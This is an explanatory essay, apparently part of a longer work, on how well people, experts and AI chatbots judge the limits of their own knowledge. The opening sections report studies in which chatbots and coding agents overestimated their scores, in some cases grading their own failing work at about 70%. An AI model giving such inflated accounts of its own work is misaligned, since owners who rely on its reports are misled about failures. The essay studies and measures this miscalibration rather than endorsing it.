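Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same three tests and asked them to estimate their total score before and after each one. One test asked them to identify 20 quick sketches. The other two had 22 trivia questions and 30 questions about an unnamed university, each with two possible answers. Everyone first had a few practice questions with feedback. Between 110 and 164 people took each test, and each chatbot took it 30 or 100 times. The table gives the average number of correct answers, followed by the estimates made before and after the test.

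| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 (13.1 → 12.9) | 11.5 (11.2 → 9.7) | 15.5 (18.0 → 16.7) |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 (13.2 → 16.1) | 13.8 (17.1 → 17.2) | 16.3 (22.7 → 22.9) |
| Gemini | 0.9 (10.0 → 14.4) | 9.8 (14.8 → 16.5) | 16.7 (17.8 → 20.2) |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 16.2 (14.1 → 15.1) | 19.3 (18.9 → 20.3) |
| Claude Haiku | – | 13.2 (14.8 → 13.7) | 14.1 (18.0 → 17.5) |

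Gemini identified fewer than one in 20 sketches, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. People lowered their estimates on all three tests. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use their experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots can't.

Claude Haiku lowered its estimate both times and ended up closer to the truth, although the university's news story, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. On the trivia test, people's estimates started out about right but then fell too low, below the 11 right answers they would have got by tossing a coin. Their typical error fell clearly only on the sketches. They were also poor at telling which of their quiz answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.52. A lower estimate after a hard test may therefore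 reflect general discouragement as much as insight.

These chatbots date from 2023 to early 2025. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study of newer models, in which agents rebuilt existing programs and then scored their own work without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently scored itself too high. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points, but its work averaged about 97%, which left little room to overestimate. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol each guessed around 70% when their true scores were 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

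The same researchers asked agents how long a task would take them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts looked far too long. Neither model's forecasts distinguished its quick tasks from its slow ones. With later models, access to documentation and a chance to try the program did not consistently reduce the error.

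### Whether training can supply the forecast

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between forecast and accuracy on topics left out of training rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But Yax and colleagues found that forecasts tracked true accuracy only on questions similar to the training questions, where a model could learn how often it was right on each topic. On questions unlike the training data, forecasts mostly tracked how strongly a model favoured one option, so they stayed high for errors the model would make consistently.

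Knowing which tasks are hard also differs from knowing which attempt will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small agent on simulated household tasks. Without special training, the agent's confidence in the first few steps had an AUROC of about 0.83 for separating tasks, but only 0.46 to 0.68, depending on the test, for separating good and bad attempts at the same task. Separating tasks is enough to decide whether to hand one over, but deciding whether to restart an attempt requires separating good attempts from bad ones.

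### What an overestimate costs

Suppose a failed attempt costs £100 to repair, a successful one costs nothing, and a specialist who always succeeds charges £40. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, an attempt costs (1 − *p*) × £100 on average. Attempting the task is cheaper than hiring the specialist only if *p* is above 60%.

An agent with Gemini 3 Pro's figures estimates a 77% chance of success, expects an attempt to cost £23, and goes ahead. Its true success rate is 22%, so an attempt costs £78 on average. The overestimate leads to the wrong choice when the specialist charges between £23 and £78. At lower prices the agent would hand the task over anyway, and at higher prices attempting it is the right choice. The next table gives the cost of 100 tasks when the specialist charges £40 each.

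| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attempt everything | £7,800 |
| Hand over everything | £4,000 |
| Attempt the 20 most promising tasks, of which 10 succeed | £4,200 |
| Attempt only the 22 that will succeed | £3,120 |

Correcting the average estimate saves £3,800, and perfect discrimination would save another £880. The third policy has an AUROC of 0.66, higher than any in Kaddour and colleagues' results above, but it costs more than handing every task to the specialist. This is because even the tasks it rates most promising succeed only half the time, below the 60% threshold. If the specialist charged £60, the threshold would fall to 40% and the same discrimination would save £200.

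Models can often do this sort of calculation. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models decided whether to delegate jobs to an unreliable partner or pay for a backup, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in 962 of 972 decisions. But those decisions concerned a partner's reliability, and the agent above goes wrong because it misestimates its own.

An estimate of an agent's chance of success need not come from the agent. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior in various situations. A model predicted no better when given its own record than when given another model's, and a separate model that read the record predicted better than the model it described. If the same holds for success at tasks, an owner who has logged 100 attempts with a 22% success rate should use that rate and ignore the agent's forecast of 77%. The log applies only to similar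 tasks, so the agent's forecast matters most for new kinds of work, where it is also hardest to check.

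## How well people and experts judge the limits of their knowledge

People can often tell that they know something even when they can't yet recall it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two experiments on it, with 22 and 16 participants. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, predicted whether they would recognise the answers they couldn't recall, and then took a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were a fairly good guide to which answers they recognised.

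Dozens of later experiments used Hart's method. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the standard result as better than chance but far from perfect. They also tested 32 students. When a student couldn't recall two answers and later recognised only one of them, the student had felt surer of knowing that one about 65% of the time. Some of the errors come from the test, because a student who doesn't know an answer can still guess it from four options.

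Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, attributes the feeling of knowing an answer to whatever relevant information comes to mind while a person searches their memory, whether or not it is correct. A person who remembers several wrong facts about a topic may therefore feel that they know the answer.

### Fast and slow "don't know"

Most people can say at once that they don't know the phone number of Woody Allen's parents, an example from Koriat (1995). The psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed in 1981 that people first check whether they have any relevant information, and examine it only if they find some. *The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) repeats two of their examples. A person could answer "don't know" immediately when asked whether Margaret Thatcher used an electric toothbrush, but might think about half-remembered geography before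 giving up on whether Kiev was in Ukraine. As the theory predicts, giving people relevant but useless facts slowed their "don't know" answers. In some experiments in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, readers said "don't know" faster when a story never mentioned a matter than when it stated that the matter was unknown.

Someone who half-remembers an algebra course will find it harder to judge how much they know about Noetherian rings than a beginner, who can easily tell they know nothing because nothing comes to mind.

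Hampton and colleagues tested whether people remain unsure about the same things over time. They gave 32 students 150 statements to judge, then repeated the test a week later. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false", and the rest could also say that they were not 100% sure. On general knowledge, the extra option raised the consistency of answers from 82% to 90%. It did not make answers more consistent for statements about categories, such as whether an olive is a fruit, or about the students' own lives. People seem to have a reliable sense of which facts they lack, but not of where their own concepts are vague.

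When people are allowed to decline to answer, they do so fairly rarely. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, describes an earlier study in which people chose "I don't know" for about 25% of word puzzles, though only 55% of the solutions they submitted were right. On problems with tempting wrong answers, they opted out of 7% and got about 35% of the rest right. Ackerman considers this too little opting out, although guessing is sensible when errors carry no penalty. In three new experiments with 596 people, the share of problems they gave up on varied with the task, but their confidence when they gave up stayed about the same. A fixed confidence threshold like this is appropriate for only one size of penalty for errors.

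### Harder questions, more overconfidence

People are usually too confident in the answers they do give. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that, typically, about 60% of answers given with 70% confidence are right, as are about 75% of those given with 90% confidence. Answers that people call certain are wrong about 20% of the time, and people have been willing to bet money on them.

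In their 1977 paper *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew more were better calibrated, but only up to a point. When participants judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, they were right 53% of the time and 68% confident on average. When they predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. Overconfidence was greatest when accuracy was near chance and shrank as accuracy rose towards 80%. Above that level, people tended to be underconfident.

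Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect. Confidence changes less than accuracy partly because people often can't tell how hard a question is. The confidence scale also contributes. With two possible answers, it runs from 50% to 100%, so a person who is right half the time can only be overconfident, and a person who is always right can only be underconfident.

### Experts when they are right and when they are wrong

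*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared how confident experts and non-experts were in their answers to questions on climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers. But they were at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers, and their resolution, meaning how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was similarly low.

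An invented example shows how these results fit together.

| | Answers right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 75% | 87% | 7 points |
| Non-expert | 50% | 75% | 65% | 70% | 20 points |

The expert is better calibrated because they make fewer errors. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* explains the real result the same way. If a harder quiz cut the expert's accuracy to 50% and their confidence stayed at 90% and 75%, they would be overconfident by 32.5 points. Similarly, according to *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, a commentary by the American Council on Science and Health, the experts in the study lost their advantage in calibration and were more overconfident than the public once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of the questions.

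Han and Dunning conclude that expertise obscures people's awareness of what they do not know. Another explanation, less critical of experts, is that they already know the answers that are merely obscure, so a disproportionate share of their errors occur on questions where the evidence is misleading. Under either explanation, an expert's answer is more likely to be right than a non-expert's, but the expert's confidence does little to show which answers are wrong. Consulting a second independent expert may therefore be more useful than asking the first how sure they are.

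### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Dunning is better known for a claim about people with little skill, made with Justin Kruger in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999). In four studies, participants took tests of humour, grammar or logic and estimated how they had done compared with others. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. In the results that Scientific American describes, the top quarter put themselves at only the 68th, close to the bottom quarter's estimate.

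Kruger and Dunning explained this as a dual burden. Judging an answer takes the same skill as producing one, so someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes bad sentences and sees nothing wrong with them. As evidence, they reported that training people in the skill helped them recognise how limited their ability had been.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller replied in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that two ordinary facts produce the same graph. One is regression to the mean: people with very low scores have usually had some bad luck. The other is that most people think they are better than average. A small simulation shows the effect:

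1. Sixteen students take a test. Four have a typical score of 40, four of 50, four of 60 and four of 70.
2. Within each group of four, luck changes the students' scores by −12, −4, +4 and +12.
3. In one version, every student knows their typical score exactly but optimistically predicts 5 points more.
4. In another, every student has only a vague idea of it. They predict a score halfway between their typical score and the class average of 55, then add the same 5 points.

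| Quarter of the class | Average score | Prediction, exact self-knowledge | Error | Prediction, vague self-knowledge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 36.5 | 47.5 | +11 | 53.75 | +17.25 |
| Second | 50 | 55 | +5 | 57.5 | +7.5 |
| Third | 60 | 65 | +5 | 62.5 | +2.5 |
| Top | 73.5 | 72.5 | −1 | 66.25 | −7.25 |

In both versions, the worst performers seem the most deluded, even though all the students within each version have equally good self-knowledge. Researchers writing in Fortune (2023) also describe reproducing the effect by assigning random scores and random self-assessments to 1,154 fictional people.

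A second test removes the influence of luck. If the researcher keeps students in their original quarters, the quarters should average 42.5, 50, 60 and 67.5 on the new test. Students with exact self-knowledge now overestimate by 5 points in every quarter. But those with vague self-knowledge still overestimate by about 11 points in the bottom quarter and underestimate by about 1 point in the top.

*The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) defends the effect by citing a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades, then compared their predicted and actual marks on a new exam. The effect was smaller but still present. Luck therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the same pattern could appear if students of all abilities were similarly vague and optimistic in their predictions.

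Deciding between the accounts requires people's confidence in each answer. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, had 151 students and graduates choose the missing piece of a pattern from two options. They used 48 puzzles to rank the participants' skill. On 90 further puzzles, participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their overall performance. The usual graph appeared, but the confidence ratings did not fit the dual-burden account:

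- Poor performers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, but they made equally efficient use of the information they had.
- They were less confident overall than good performers.
- Everyone was about equally unsure of their wrong answers, and good performers were much surer of their right ones.

In the statistical analysis, differences in performance produced the effect, and differences in self-knowledge slightly reduced it. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the dual-burden account.

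Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, came to a more favourable conclusion after two studies of logic and grammar, each with over 3,500 people. The model that best fitted their data assumed that poor performers are worse at judging whether an answer is right. The two teams therefore agree that poor performers are worse at this, but disagree about whether it causes their inflated estimates.

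The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested for 20 years at 5% compound interest, which grows to £265. People who assume that the money grows by the same amount each year confidently answer £200, while people with no theory of how it grows are more aware that they don't know. Pattern puzzles probably offer fewer wrong methods that feel right, so they may be poorly suited to detecting incompetence that people don't notice in themselves.

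Dunning also cites a resuscitation test that 36 of 95 medical students failed. Only three of the 36 recognised their failure before seeing a video of themselves, and 17 did afterwards. This evidence does not rely on dividing people into quarters, but general optimism could also explain it, unless the students who passed were better at predicting their result than those who failed.

Even the direction of the Dunning-Kruger effect is now in dispute. Chris Dawson and David de Meza reanalysed large replications with a method that allows for randomness in both scores and predictions, and found that the most able people tend to be the most overconfident, according to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*. The original graph is therefore poor evidence that incompetence itself keeps people from recognising it. However, a weak performer's high opinion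 of their own work can be just as wrong and harmful if it comes from ordinary optimism.

### Claiming knowledge of things that don't exist

Researchers can avoid arguments about scores by asking people about things that nobody could know. In 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were invented. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more familiarity with the invented terms, and the same pattern appeared with other topics. It persisted even when the researchers warned people that some terms were fictitious. In another experiment, taking an easy geography quiz rather than a hard one made people feel more expert and claim to know more about places that don't exist.

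Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing fits these results. Both words in "annualized credit" are familiar, so someone who knows a little finance recalls relevant information and may mistake it for knowledge of the term.

Feeling like an expert makes people more likely to claim knowledge they don't have, but Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that people with more real knowledge were less likely to do so. The journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP* (2024), describes this effect as modest across 17 studies.

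People also overrate how well they understand real things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters, then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain a device. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, for film plots and for procedures such as baking biscuits, so the drop was more than a general loss of confidence after being tested. People notice at once when they can't recall a capital, but they can picture a zip, name its parts and watch it work without noticing that they can't explain it.

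Trying to explain something is an easy way to test one's own competence, and recognising ignorance can change whom people listen to. *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports five studies in which making people feel ignorant increased their openness to expert opinion over public opinion.

### Things nobody knows, and things left to chance

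Sometimes the best answer an expert can give is that nobody can know. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, tested whether listeners recognize this. For each question, one supposed expert gave an exact number and another said that a precise answer was impossible. Half the questions had knowable answers, such as the number of keys on a piano, and half did not, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone National Park. For the unknowable questions, the table shows how often people preferred the expert who admitted ignorance.

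| Group | Chose the expert who said "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 28% |
| First grade | 27% |
| Second and third grade | 47% |
| Fourth to sixth grade | 74% |
| Adults | 90% |

In a second experiment, children aged five to eight realised that such facts would be hard to find out, but still tended to choose the confident expert. The adults did well on questions where an exact answer is obviously absurd. This doesn't show that laypeople could spot false precision in an economic forecast, or that real experts admit their ignorance when they should.

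Adults also distinguish chance from ignorance in everyday speech. Craig Fox, Gülden Ülkümen and Bertram Malle found that people tend to say "I'm 80% sure" about matters they regard as knowable, and "there's an 80% chance" about matters they regard as random. In 2017, David Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen reported that people gave probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when they thought an event was knowable in principle. In one study, among people who agreed about the relative strength of basketball teams, those who saw game results as less random gave more extreme forecasts. In another, the researchers changed only how randomly they selected the events, and judgements became less extreme as selection became more random. More extreme judgements could improve resolution but worsen calibration.

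People notice which kind of uncertainty they face, but may draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person who doesn't know an answer has no reason to move away from 50% just because somebody could know it. A claim about Noetherian rings is knowable, for example, but a beginner's forecast should still be closer to 50% than an algebraist's.

### Whether miscalibration is irrational

Most of the psychologists who found overconfidence treated it as a failure of reasoning. The philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes this inference in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020). He points out that a calibration study measures how confident people are and how often they are right, but not how confident they should have been given their evidence. A person's confidence can differ from their accuracy even when they reason perfectly.

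One of his examples resembles the coin from the box. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws one coin to toss 100 times. The rational forecast for each toss is 60% heads. But all 100 tosses will land the same way, so a rational forecaster is certain to be badly miscalibrated.

Answers to quiz questions are seldom all right or all wrong together like this, but the choice of questions can have a similar effect. Suppose a person judges which of two cities is larger by picking the more famous one. The rule gives the right answer for 75 pairs out of 100, and the person is 75% confident every time. A researcher makes a hard quiz from the 25 pairs where the rule fails and 25 where it works, then uses the remaining 50 pairs for an easy quiz. The person gets 50% right on the hard quiz and 100% on the easy one, with 75% confidence on both. This produces the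 hard–easy effect without any mistake in reasoning. Dorst gave several dozen people a short quiz with questions such as whether Rome or Madrid is bigger (Madrid is). They were 64% confident on average and got 44% right.

Dorst accepts that miscalibration is evidence of irrationality under controlled conditions, for instance when the questions are unrelated and chosen at random. In other cases, he says, researchers should work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on the same test, then compare real people with that figure. He argues that rational people would show versions of both the hard–easy and Dunning–Kruger effects.

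His objection is strongest against studies that use a few deliberately surprising questions. It is weaker where people have had years of feedback, because someone who keeps getting misleading questions should learn to allow for them. It is also a weak defense of answers given with 100% confidence, since anyone who has been confidently wrong about trivia has a reason to be less than certain. A listener who knows a speaker's record can correct for overconfidence without deciding whether it is irrational.

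## Known unknowns in forecasting

Forecasters often need evidence that nobody has yet, whereas someone can look up the answer to a quiz question. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) tested whether people become overconfident because they overlook such gaps. Many earlier psychologists had blamed overconfidence on how people treat the evidence they have, especially their habit of looking for reasons to favour an answer they already prefer. The standard remedy, which Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested in 1980, was to make people consider why another answer might be right, whereas Walters and colleagues asked people what they didn't know.

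Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that people focus on how strongly their evidence points one way and neglect its reliability, which is close to what Keynes called weight. For example, three heads in three tosses may look more suspicious than 60 heads in 100, though the longer record is much better evidence that a coin is biased.

### Listing what is missing

In the first study, 134 students answered ten two-option questions, such as which of two US presidents held office first. For three of the questions, they also listed their reasons for being more or less confident, and later rated how much each reason concerned something they knew or didn't know. One student reasoned that Andrew Jackson was among the best presidents and that the best ones came first. Another said they knew little about Jackson. Most students listed more known things than unknown ones. On average, students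 were 67.4% confident and got 62.2% right.

Confidence was 3.1 percentage points lower for each extra point towards "unknown" on the seven-point scale, but accuracy did not change significantly. How strongly the reasons favoured the chosen answer predicted confidence much less well. These are only correlations, and people who already feel unsure may be more likely to mention what they don't know.

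The other two studies were experiments. In the second, 254 people answered questions with four options. Before stating their confidence, one group listed two missing facts that would have helped, another gave two reasons in favour of options they had rejected, and a third group did neither. In the third study, 250 people answered ten two-option questions normally and ten more with one of the two prompts.

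| | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Second study, alternatives | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Second study, unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Third study, before the alternatives prompt | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
| Third study, with the alternatives prompt | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |
| Third study, before the unknowns prompt | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
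| Third study, with the unknowns prompt | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |

In the second study, prompting people to consider alternatives did not change their confidence but improved their answers, probably because some found a better case for an option they had rejected and switched to it. Prompting people to name unknowns lowered confidence in both studies and had no significant effect on accuracy. It lowered confidence more than considering alternatives did, though only marginally so in the second study. The two prompts did not differ significantly in how much overconfidence remained in either study, so the claim that naming unknowns reduces overconfidence more is still weak.

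A prompt that lowered everybody's confidence would worsen the calibration of people who were not overconfident. The third study could test for this because it drew its questions at random from nine subjects. In the four subjects where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food and the atomic weights of elements, naming unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In the other five, which included life expectancy and the populations of US states, people were already well calibrated or slightly underconfident, and the prompt had no significant effect. This is what we would expect if the prompt reveals real gaps. But the difference between the two sets of subjects narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.063), and all three studies used quiz questions instead of forecasts. The result also needs independent replication. Hu and Simmons (2022) list the prompt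 among successful ways to reduce overconfidence, but they rely on the original studies.

Participants who named unknowns wrote that they didn't know the size of a car's engine, the state of the Greek economy or how popular cinemas were when a film came out. The instructions also allowed answers such as not knowing what a certain car model is. So a beginner asked the question about Noetherian rings could easily follow them by writing that they don't know what either technical term means.

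Walters and colleagues divide unknown unknowns into those a person could recognise if prompted, which they call retrievable, and those the person would first have to learn about. For example, an intelligence analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons may forget to ask whether it has enriched uranium. A prompt could remind her, but only if she already knows that such weapons need enriched material. Prompts should therefore work best for people who know a subject well but forget to use some of what they know, much like the mechanics who overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree.

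### Political experts inside and outside their field

If expertise helps people recognise gaps in their knowledge, experts should be better calibrated in their own field than outside it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this over almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts took part in the project, making about 29,000 predictions on subjects such as economic growth, wars and the survival of states. For a typical question, they divided the probability among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength.

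Tetlock also had experts forecast outside their fields, with specialists on Russia making predictions about South Africa and vice versa. He told Van Nuys (2005), in *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*, that this made little difference to their accuracy. Events the experts rated 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, and events they rated 70% likely happened about half the time. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts barely did better than assigning each outcome a one-in-three chance, and knowledge of a subject increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

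Moore and colleagues report that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. The figure was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own field, but only about 3 for short-term forecasts outside it. This gap can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the time horizon also differs. Long-term forecasts are harder, and harder questions produce more overconfidence whoever answers them. Forecasters inside and outside a field were similarly accurate, which is better evidence that specialists overrate what their knowledge adds.

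Even so, the swap compared one kind of political expert with another. Both groups did better than undergraduates, so the results don't imply that a beginner could replace an algebraist on a question about rings. They apply to a field where decades of study don't enable people to beat simple rules, such as predicting that nothing will change. The questions may also have put experts at a disadvantage, an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan that Collins discusses in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. And Tetlock promised his experts anonymity to get them to take part, so their reputations weren't at stake.

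Tetlock called experts who explained everything by one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and had better discrimination. They were also readier to learn from surprising results, moving their beliefs by 59% of the amount that their own earlier probabilities implied, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If a surprise should have raised a belief from 50% to 80%, a typical fox would have raised it to about 68% and a typical hedgehog to about 56%.

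In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock still credits political experts with asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. Forecasters need these skills to turn unknown unknowns into known unknowns, even if someone else then supplies the probabilities.

### What a tournament changed

The tournament that Moore and colleagues analysed gave forecasters much of what Tetlock's experts had lacked, including public rankings, regular feedback and a Brier score for every question. A research agency of the US intelligence community ran it from 2011. The organisers chose hard questions, leaving out events they considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely. The forecasters were still overconfident by only about 2 points, compared with an average of 9 in a review of earlier studies.

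The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, to use statistical models where they were suitable, and to watch for overconfidence and excessive caution.

| | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
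| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training worked mainly by lowering confidence, and teams by raising accuracy. For people working alone, training halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted throughout the forecasting year. Teamwork without training didn't reduce overconfidence significantly. The teams were unusual because their members never met and had no reason to please one another. Researchers still dispute how far such training would carry over to other kinds of judgement, as Tetlock acknowledges in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*.

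The forecasters were worst calibrated at the top of the probability scale. They gave an outcome a 100% chance in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those outcomes happened. Outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. Most of the error came from extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened, when the least information was available.

Otherwise, forecasters' confidence closely tracked how much information they had. As a question's closing date approached, accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. Forecasters were worse at rating their own expertise. When asked which fifth of the group they belonged to on a question, from 1 (least expert) to 5 (most expert), they gave an average answer of 2.44, whereas accurate ratings would have averaged 3. They therefore underrated themselves relative to others, while slightly overrating the accuracy of their forecasts. Moore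 and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to notice that they know more than they did last month than to guess how much others know.

Forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first. The researchers could not explain why even people who worked alone without training did so well. They warn that people seldom get such clear questions or prompt results in everyday life.

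### Ranges that are too narrow

For quantities such as prices, a forecaster can state a range and the probability that the result will fall inside it. The range accounts for both randomness and the forecaster's ignorance, and anyone can check a set of such ranges by counting how often the results fall inside them. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior financial executives over ten years. Returns fell inside the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

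McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs* reports that the average stated range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual market returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve and the forecasts are centred correctly, a range about a third of the proper width would catch roughly 34% of returns, close to the actual share. Narrow ranges alone could therefore explain nearly the whole failure. The period included the financial crisis, but the ranges were also too narrow in calmer years.

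The executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and results fell outside their ranges most often at those times. Those who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also did so for their own companies, which they presumably knew far better. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) covers 14,800 forecasts from executives who forecast more than once. These executives widened their ranges after a result fell outside them, but the ranges stayed far too narrow. Their central forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, so they mainly misjudged how wrong they might be.

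Professional economists judge their own uncertainty better over short periods. In a quarterly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, economists assign probabilities to different ranges of growth and inflation. Using data from 1982 to 2022, New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro found that their stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors on average for forecasts of up to about a year, but not beyond. Over longer periods, they underestimate how much conditions can change, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024).

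The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a worse result from 16,559 forecasts in the same survey. The economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were right only two-thirds of the time. This tests whether the outcome fell where a forecaster expected it, not whether the average size of errors matched the stated uncertainty. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) attributes errors in the survey to economists trusting their private information too much.

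The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author offer a kinder explanation of narrow ranges. A range of 1 million to 1 billion for the population of the United Kingdom is certain to be right but gives a listener almost no information, so people may accept a higher risk of error to say something more useful. This could explain many of the narrow ranges people give in conversation. It is a weaker excuse for the executives, because their ranges were supposed to contain 80% of results, and a reader who relied on that figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

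In the experiments in *The boundary effect*, people judging forecasts treated the edges of a range as the line between right and wrong. They considered every result inside a wide range equally well predicted, but called the same result a miss if it fell outside a narrower range, even one meant to capture only half of all outcomes. Forecasters who want to look right therefore have a reason to give wide ranges, even though narrow ones can make them look more knowledgeable.

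Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people were less overconfident when they gave separate lower and upper limits than when they gave a single 80% range. Walters and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that naming unknowns might also help, because a person estimating the cost of an advertising campaign has no obvious "alternative" to consider but can easily list what they don't know about it.

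### Reporting likelihood and confidence separately

Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, give many of their judgements both a likelihood and a confidence level. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how good the basis for the judgement is. The IPCC rates confidence from very low to very high, according to how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. US intelligence standards forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them.

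Forecasters often express likelihood in words, whose meanings vary. "Likely" means at least 66% in an IPCC report and 55% to 80% in an American intelligence report. Without an official scale, the range is much wider. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, which makes such a forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

Sceptics question the value of attaching a confidence level to a probability, since the probability should already reflect the quality of the evidence. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser defended the practice in 2018, but argued that "confidence" combines three things a decision-maker needs to know separately: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Two estimates of 50% can differ in all three respects,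 so a single confidence rating is not enough.

| | Reliability of the evidence | Range of reasonable opinion | Response to new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | high | 50% only | none before the toss |
| Coin from the box | high for the box, none for this coin | 50% for anyone who has not seen it land | one toss moves it to 0% or 100% |
| Noetherian rings | none | anything, among beginners | an algebraist moves it to nearly 0% |

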